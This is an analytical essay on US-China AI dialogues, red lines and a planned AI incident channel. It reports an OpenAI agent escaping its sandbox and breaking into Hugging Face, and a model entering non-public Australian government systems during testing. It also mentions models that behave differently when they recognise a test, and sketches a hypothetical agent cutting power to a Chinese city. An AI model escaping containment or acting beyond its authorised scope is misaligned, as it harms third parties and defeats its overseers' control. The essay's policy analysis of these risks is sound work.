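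A Chinese model played a smaller role in the response than some retellings suggest. Hugging Face's AI detection tools raised the alarm. When its staff tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, according to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, which quotes Hugging Face's account. Xiao says the model helped contain the agent, but Hugging Face describes it only as helping with the investigation.

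Xiao also takes the incident as a sign of how important international cooperation is, but Sherman's word, "interdependence", describes it better. Hugging Face used a model that Z.ai had already published, so nobody in China had to cooperate or even know about the attack.

The incident also shows a conflict within the safety agenda over open-weight models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that attackers don't respect guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities, which open models spread fastest. Three months earlier, the London signatories had wanted governments to be able to delay the most capable open-weight releases, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Both have a point. The Ditchley demand to shut down "all copies" of a dangerous system is already close to impossible to meet for a model like GLM 5.2. The chief executive of its developer, Z.ai (formerly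 Zhipu AI), signed the Beijing red lines.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's agent crossed the red line on cyberattacks. Hugging Face says the agent acted autonomously, but the scientists never set a figure for what counts as "serious" harm. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of a system for a while, but weaker evidence that the result would be catastrophic, because the victim noticed the attack and stopped it.

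If the agent had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent days unable to tell whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack. Xiao warns that governments in that position could retaliate over a technical failure. The military dialogue's war games explored the same danger, which in this case would begin with a commercial model.

### Statements without force

Like everyone in Track II, IDAIS's signatories can't bind a government, and few of them can bind a company. In 2023 and 2024 they asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but developers were free to ignore them. The Brookings glossary doesn't bind anyone either, but a limit on frontier models is harder to put into effect than a military order because it needs either a law or the consent of companies that may lose money by it. The scientists respond that they are writing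 proposals for governments to enact, and in London they asked for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They are right to ask for one, although governments would still have to do the harder work of enacting it.

Experts don't agree on the details of red lines for AI. At a 2025 meeting in Athens, participants named seven areas for red lines, including both loss of control and lethal autonomous weapons. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) says the specific lines "do not represent full consensus".

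Supporters can point to the Cold War, which showed that enemies can develop ways to check on each other. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, who works at CISS, wants scientists from both countries to work out checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also calls it naive to think that verification can take the politics out of the technology, and counts the placement of red lines among the political questions. Better tests could show whether a model can cause $10 million of damage, but not whether $10 million is the right limit.

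### Talking without leaking

A technical conversation about safety can also teach a rival how to build better AI. In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for IAPS, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two dangers. Proliferation means spreading knowledge of how to build systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it safer but also more useful, including to an army. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how advanced a country's systems are when its government would rather keep that secret. This can happen without anyone mentioning a capability. If an engineer says that a company has just started testing whether its models can help with bioweapons, listeners may conclude that its newest model can.

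The paper's advice is to choose subjects that people can discuss from public information:

| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | How to organise risk assessments and outside audits | How a developer audits a particular model, in detail |
| Red lines | What complying with an existing line would involve | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Preventing proliferation | Norms for publishing research | How a company secures its model weights |
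| Technical safety | How to keep AI systems safe when they interact, or detect odd behaviour | Methods that also make models more useful |

IAPS's earlier guide for organisers advises against focusing on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. This directly supports the frontier agenda, but the guide is not an independent source, because one of its three authors, Fynn Heide, went on to run the forum that organises IDAIS. The guide also recommends setting rules against sharing technical specifics and choosing participants who will follow them, and it suggests inviting people from third countries so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two powers.

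These precautions limit what participants can discuss. Guest and Williams admit that talks about red lines or safety risks might be more productive if people could draw on non-public information, such as problems they had seen in unreleased models. One side may also welcome disclosures that the other considers leaks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value official safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read that too, and may brief their scientists with it in mind.

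### Who would be slowing down whom?

Each side has reason to suspect the other's motives. If both stopped advancing AI now, the United States would keep its lead, so Beijing may see a call for limits as a way to hold China back. If only American companies slowed down, China could catch up, and Washington may suspect Beijing of wanting that. Xiao gives recent examples of this distrust. The US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the model.

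Some of IDAIS's proposals would make this worse. In Beijing the scientists suggested that countries whose rules fall short should lose access to global markets, and in Venice they suggested building safety mechanisms into AI chips. Chinese officials, who already face American chip controls, would probably see both as further restrictions of the same kind.

One way around the problem is to hold discussions without bargaining. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "parallel" discussions, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts as its framework. Each side describes how it tests its models and limits particular risks, and neither makes its precautions depend on a concession from the other. For example, an American developer should want to stop its agents from escaping whether or not Chinese developers do the same. Parallel discussions remove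 most of the reason for suspicion because neither side asks the other to slow down. However, they don't address cases where one side would accept a burdensome limit only if the other did too, which include most of the red lines.

Sheehan defended this approach at a Brookings event on 6 October 2026. Another panellist, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." According to China Daily, Lewis said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. The cyberattack rule illustrates the lack of data, since negotiators could hardly agree on a limit that nobody has yet expressed as a number. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

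Sheehan hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition, and argued that technical exchanges could make both sides' practices safer without binding either. Lewis wasn't proposing binding limits now either, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Lewis wanted the two sides to work on shared texts, while Sheehan wanted their engineers to compare methods. Sheehan's suggestion suits a forum of scientists better, and it doesn't require the two governments to agree first on how dangerous AI is.

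Sheehan also named specific problems: how to assess the risk of losing control, how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, and how to build "sandboxes" (closed environments for testing models) that models can't escape. OpenAI's engineers presumably have a lot to share about sandboxes after one of their agents escaped in July. A better sandbox doesn't make a model more capable, so the subject looks fairly safe by Guest and Williams's standard, as long as the engineers can explain how to contain an agent without revealing too much about how theirs got out.

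## Which agenda have the two governments taken up?

The two governments have taken up a little of both agendas. In 2024 they agreed on one military principle, that humans must control nuclear weapons. Since May 2026 they have mostly discussed frontier models in their AI talks and have dealt with military crises separately.

### Geneva and after

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, focusing on military uses. Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. Technical experts need counterparts with similar expertise to compare how AI systems fail.

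Ryan Hass was blunter on the Brookings podcast, calling the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". In his account, the two sides arrived with different ideas of what was on the agenda and what they could achieve. Hass helps run an unofficial dialogue, so he has some interest in showing that officials need help, but the make-up of the delegations supports his criticism.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement. Hass's verdict could still be right, since a bad first meeting can start a useful negotiation. But the governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again for about two years.

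### The talks of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had confirmed it only informally at that point.

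Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement didn't mention an agenda. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

Trade negotiators led the talks when they began. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had said this was a practical choice because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first session on AI took place during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI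 incident alert system*, 2026).

Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They agreed to set up an AI incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications. The announcements do not connect this separate commitment to the AI incident channel.

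The two governments didn't use the same name for the dialogue. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to a White House fact sheet, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The White House accordingly announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry kept calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference probably does no harm here, because everyone knows which meeting is meant. It would matter more in an agreement that limited "super intelligence", which most experts take to mean AI far more capable than people.

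Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the two sides would compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight. Each side could also use the new channel to warn the other promptly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither pre-deployment review nor oversight.

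Beijing has given some hints of its own. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, heard from someone on the Chinese negotiating side that time had been very short in September, so the governments had left the specifics for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests three subjects:

- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
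- which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't;
- how to give more countries a voice in governing AI.

### The missing November round

It's unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for the date, and the spokesperson referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The governments still hadn't announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as planned for November. By early December neither government seems to have announced that the round had happened. The officials may have postponed it, or met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said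 he would attend.

The presidents were far apart on AI at that summit, held on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Their positions leave room for a channel for reporting accidents, which involves no regulation, but much less for the red lines that IDAIS has proposed.

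Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Such a dialogue would be a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command and control. But China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

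The official talks on AI have moved towards only the easier parts of the frontier agenda. Terrorists with powerful models and accidents that cross borders threaten both governments, and neither has to give anything up to discuss them. The governments haven't publicly agreed to limit any model or weapon, and the nuclear principle of 2024 is still the only substantive rule that either agenda has produced at the official level.

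### Does either dialogue deserve the credit?

The Brookings–CISS experts reported their understanding on nuclear weapons in April 2024, seven months before the presidents endorsed the same principle. The timing suggests that the experts may have influenced the presidents, but it doesn't prove that they did.

The American government didn't need persuading by then. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who now leads the American side of the Brookings dialogue, ran the Pentagon's policy office at the time, so the experts may have got the idea from the government. If the dialogue changed anyone's mind, it was probably in Beijing, which received the Chinese team's reports. But American officials were also pressing Beijing directly, and in May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department publicly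 asked China and Russia to make the same commitment.

The case for IDAIS depends on Ya-Qin Zhang's statement that many governments had drawn on its texts. The official 2026 agenda does resemble those texts. In Venice in 2024, IDAIS scientists called for incident reporting and for safety cases before deployment. Two years later, Bessent described an incident channel and talks on pre-deployment review.

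But there are plenty of other explanations for the incident channel. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face two months before Bessent proposed it, which would have suggested the idea to almost any official. In May, Xiao Qian of CISS and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had both called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China. A third unofficial dialogue, on the digital economy, had discussed AI and closer contact between the governments in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Bessent gave the November speech at that committee's gala, but that doesn't show that the dialogue influenced him. With this many people proposing the same thing, it's hard to give any of them much of the credit.

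Better evidence would be a distinctive detail that passed from a dialogue into an official text. Two groups could easily arrive separately at a principle as simple as "humans should decide on nuclear launch". But if a group of experts had drafted a scheme with four tiers of risk, and the governments then published one with the same tiers and the same boundaries between them, coincidence would be hard to believe.

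Something like this may be testable soon. The Brookings–CISS teams took up risk tiers and the meaning of "loss of control" in Dubai, and the same topics come first on Yuyuan Tantian's list of questions for November. This is the closest match so far between expert work and a possible official agenda. But the list's writer had interviewed a core participant in the unofficial talks, so the list may partly reflect that participant's hopes.

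Testimony from a negotiator with no stake in either forum could also help, if the negotiator could name a specific memo and say what it changed. Dated drafts from before and after a briefing could help too, though governments rarely release those quickly. Without such evidence, neither forum can show that the governments would have acted differently in its absence. The fairest guess is that the Brookings dialogue made the nuclear principle somewhat easier for China to accept, and that IDAIS helped make loss of control a respectable subject for officials.

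### How far the agendas overlap

The Brookings participants now also discuss risks beyond military AI. In July R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that both countries worry about non-state actors using AI for biological or cyber attacks, and that Chinese counterparts had raised bioterrorism in particular. Hass thought the most pressing subject for official talks was AI's ability to amplify cyberattacks and threaten critical infrastructure. The scientists have similar concerns, and two of the five red lines they drew in Beijing cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

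Chinese experts tend to mix the two agendas. Cai lists loss of control and cyberattacks as subjects for cooperation, alongside red lines in nuclear command. According to an essay from CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. On this view, loss of control is already partly a military problem.

Cai also set a condition that applies to both agendas. China would exchange evaluation methods and incident reports, but wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An American proposal for a reporting threshold could therefore fail even if Chinese engineers thought the threshold sensible.

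Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground more systematically. They analysed more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in the original languages, using a scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They compared the risks raised and the ways of governing AI favoured in the documents. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms, and support for involving many kinds of stakeholder.

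This helps in choosing subjects, but it can't show that the two sides mean the same thing. The Brookings–CISS glossary found large differences in how they understand shared terms such as "meaningful human control", and they could easily differ on "reliability" too. Documents written for the public also reveal little about what either government would give up.

The two agendas cover some of the same subjects, but few people have the skills for both. Experts on military AI and experts on frontier AI risk need each other most when a failure in a commercial model looks like a military act.

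### When a malfunction looks like an attack

A mild version of this has already happened between the United States and Australia, a friendly country with little reason to suspect an American attack. According to EconoTimes, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

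Suppose instead that an American company is testing an agent on a simulated power grid, and someone has left an internet connection open. The agent finds a real electricity company in a Chinese coastal city, treats it as part of the exercise and starts switching off substations. At 2:05 a.m., 300,000 homes and a nearby naval base lose power. Chinese investigators find that the commands came from American servers and used an unpublished software flaw, which is roughly what the start of a real attack might look like.

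The Chinese side may well know about the problem first. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI's public announcement, and the company in this example might not notice anything until it checks its logs. So the first message could be a question from Beijing, and Washington would have to find out which American developer, if any, was responsible. To do that, officials would need to know whom to call at each company.

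In September, Xiao proposed emergency contact points, which would deal with part of this. Each government would name people whom the other could reach at any hour. These people would need enough authority to get answers from companies and enough technical knowledge to understand the answers.

Qi Haotian has suggested what the first message should contain. It has only five elements, so a government can send it before it understands everything:

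| Element | What Washington might write | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The agent was active outside its test environment from 2:05 to 2:50, Beijing time | The developer's engineers, from their logs |
| Sector | Electricity; no sign that it reached military networks | The developer, with specialists in power systems |
| Confidence in attribution | High confidence that the commands came from this agent | Engineers and intelligence analysts |
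| Signs of spoofing | None so far; still checking whether an outsider steered the agent | Cybersecurity investigators |
| Containment | The agent is off and its passwords no longer work; still searching for copies | Engineers who know what the model can do |

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack, and spoofing means disguising an attack so that someone else appears responsible. Both matter because a third party might want the two countries to blame each other. It's also important for the sender to state its confidence honestly, because if Washington wrote "certain" and had to correct itself an hour later, Beijing would have less reason to believe the next message.

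Containment is probably the most urgent. If the agent is off, the Chinese company can start restoring power. If a copy might still be running, the company should disconnect its systems first, even though this would prolong the blackout. Only someone who understands the model can say which is more likely.

However, a government that really was attacking would send the same message. Beijing would need something it could check, such as the agent's record of its commands, which Chinese engineers could compare with the electricity company's logs. A close match would support the claim that this agent sent the commands, but not that it did so by accident. The record would also reveal how the agent got in, so American intelligence officials might object to sharing it. China Daily reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents.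 The two governments could agree on what to share more easily before an incident than during one.

While the engineers compare logs, commanders have to decide what to do with their forces. Officers at the naval base might want to send ships to sea in case the blackout is the start of an attack. American officers would see the ships leave and might raise their own alert level. Knowing how the model escaped doesn't help much to prevent this, but specialists in crisis diplomacy know how to head it off, for instance by telling the other side that a movement is precautionary.

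EconoTimes noted that the two governments haven't said publicly who will staff the AI incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The reporting threshold is hard to set because the developer may at first see only some unexpected internet traffic. Officials will soon stop reading the alerts if companies report every such case, but a warning delayed until companies are certain may come too late.

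Staffing may be just as hard, because trade negotiators have led the AI talks while military crisis communications are a separate project. A trade official in Beijing who receives the message about the blackout has to know which military commander to alert.
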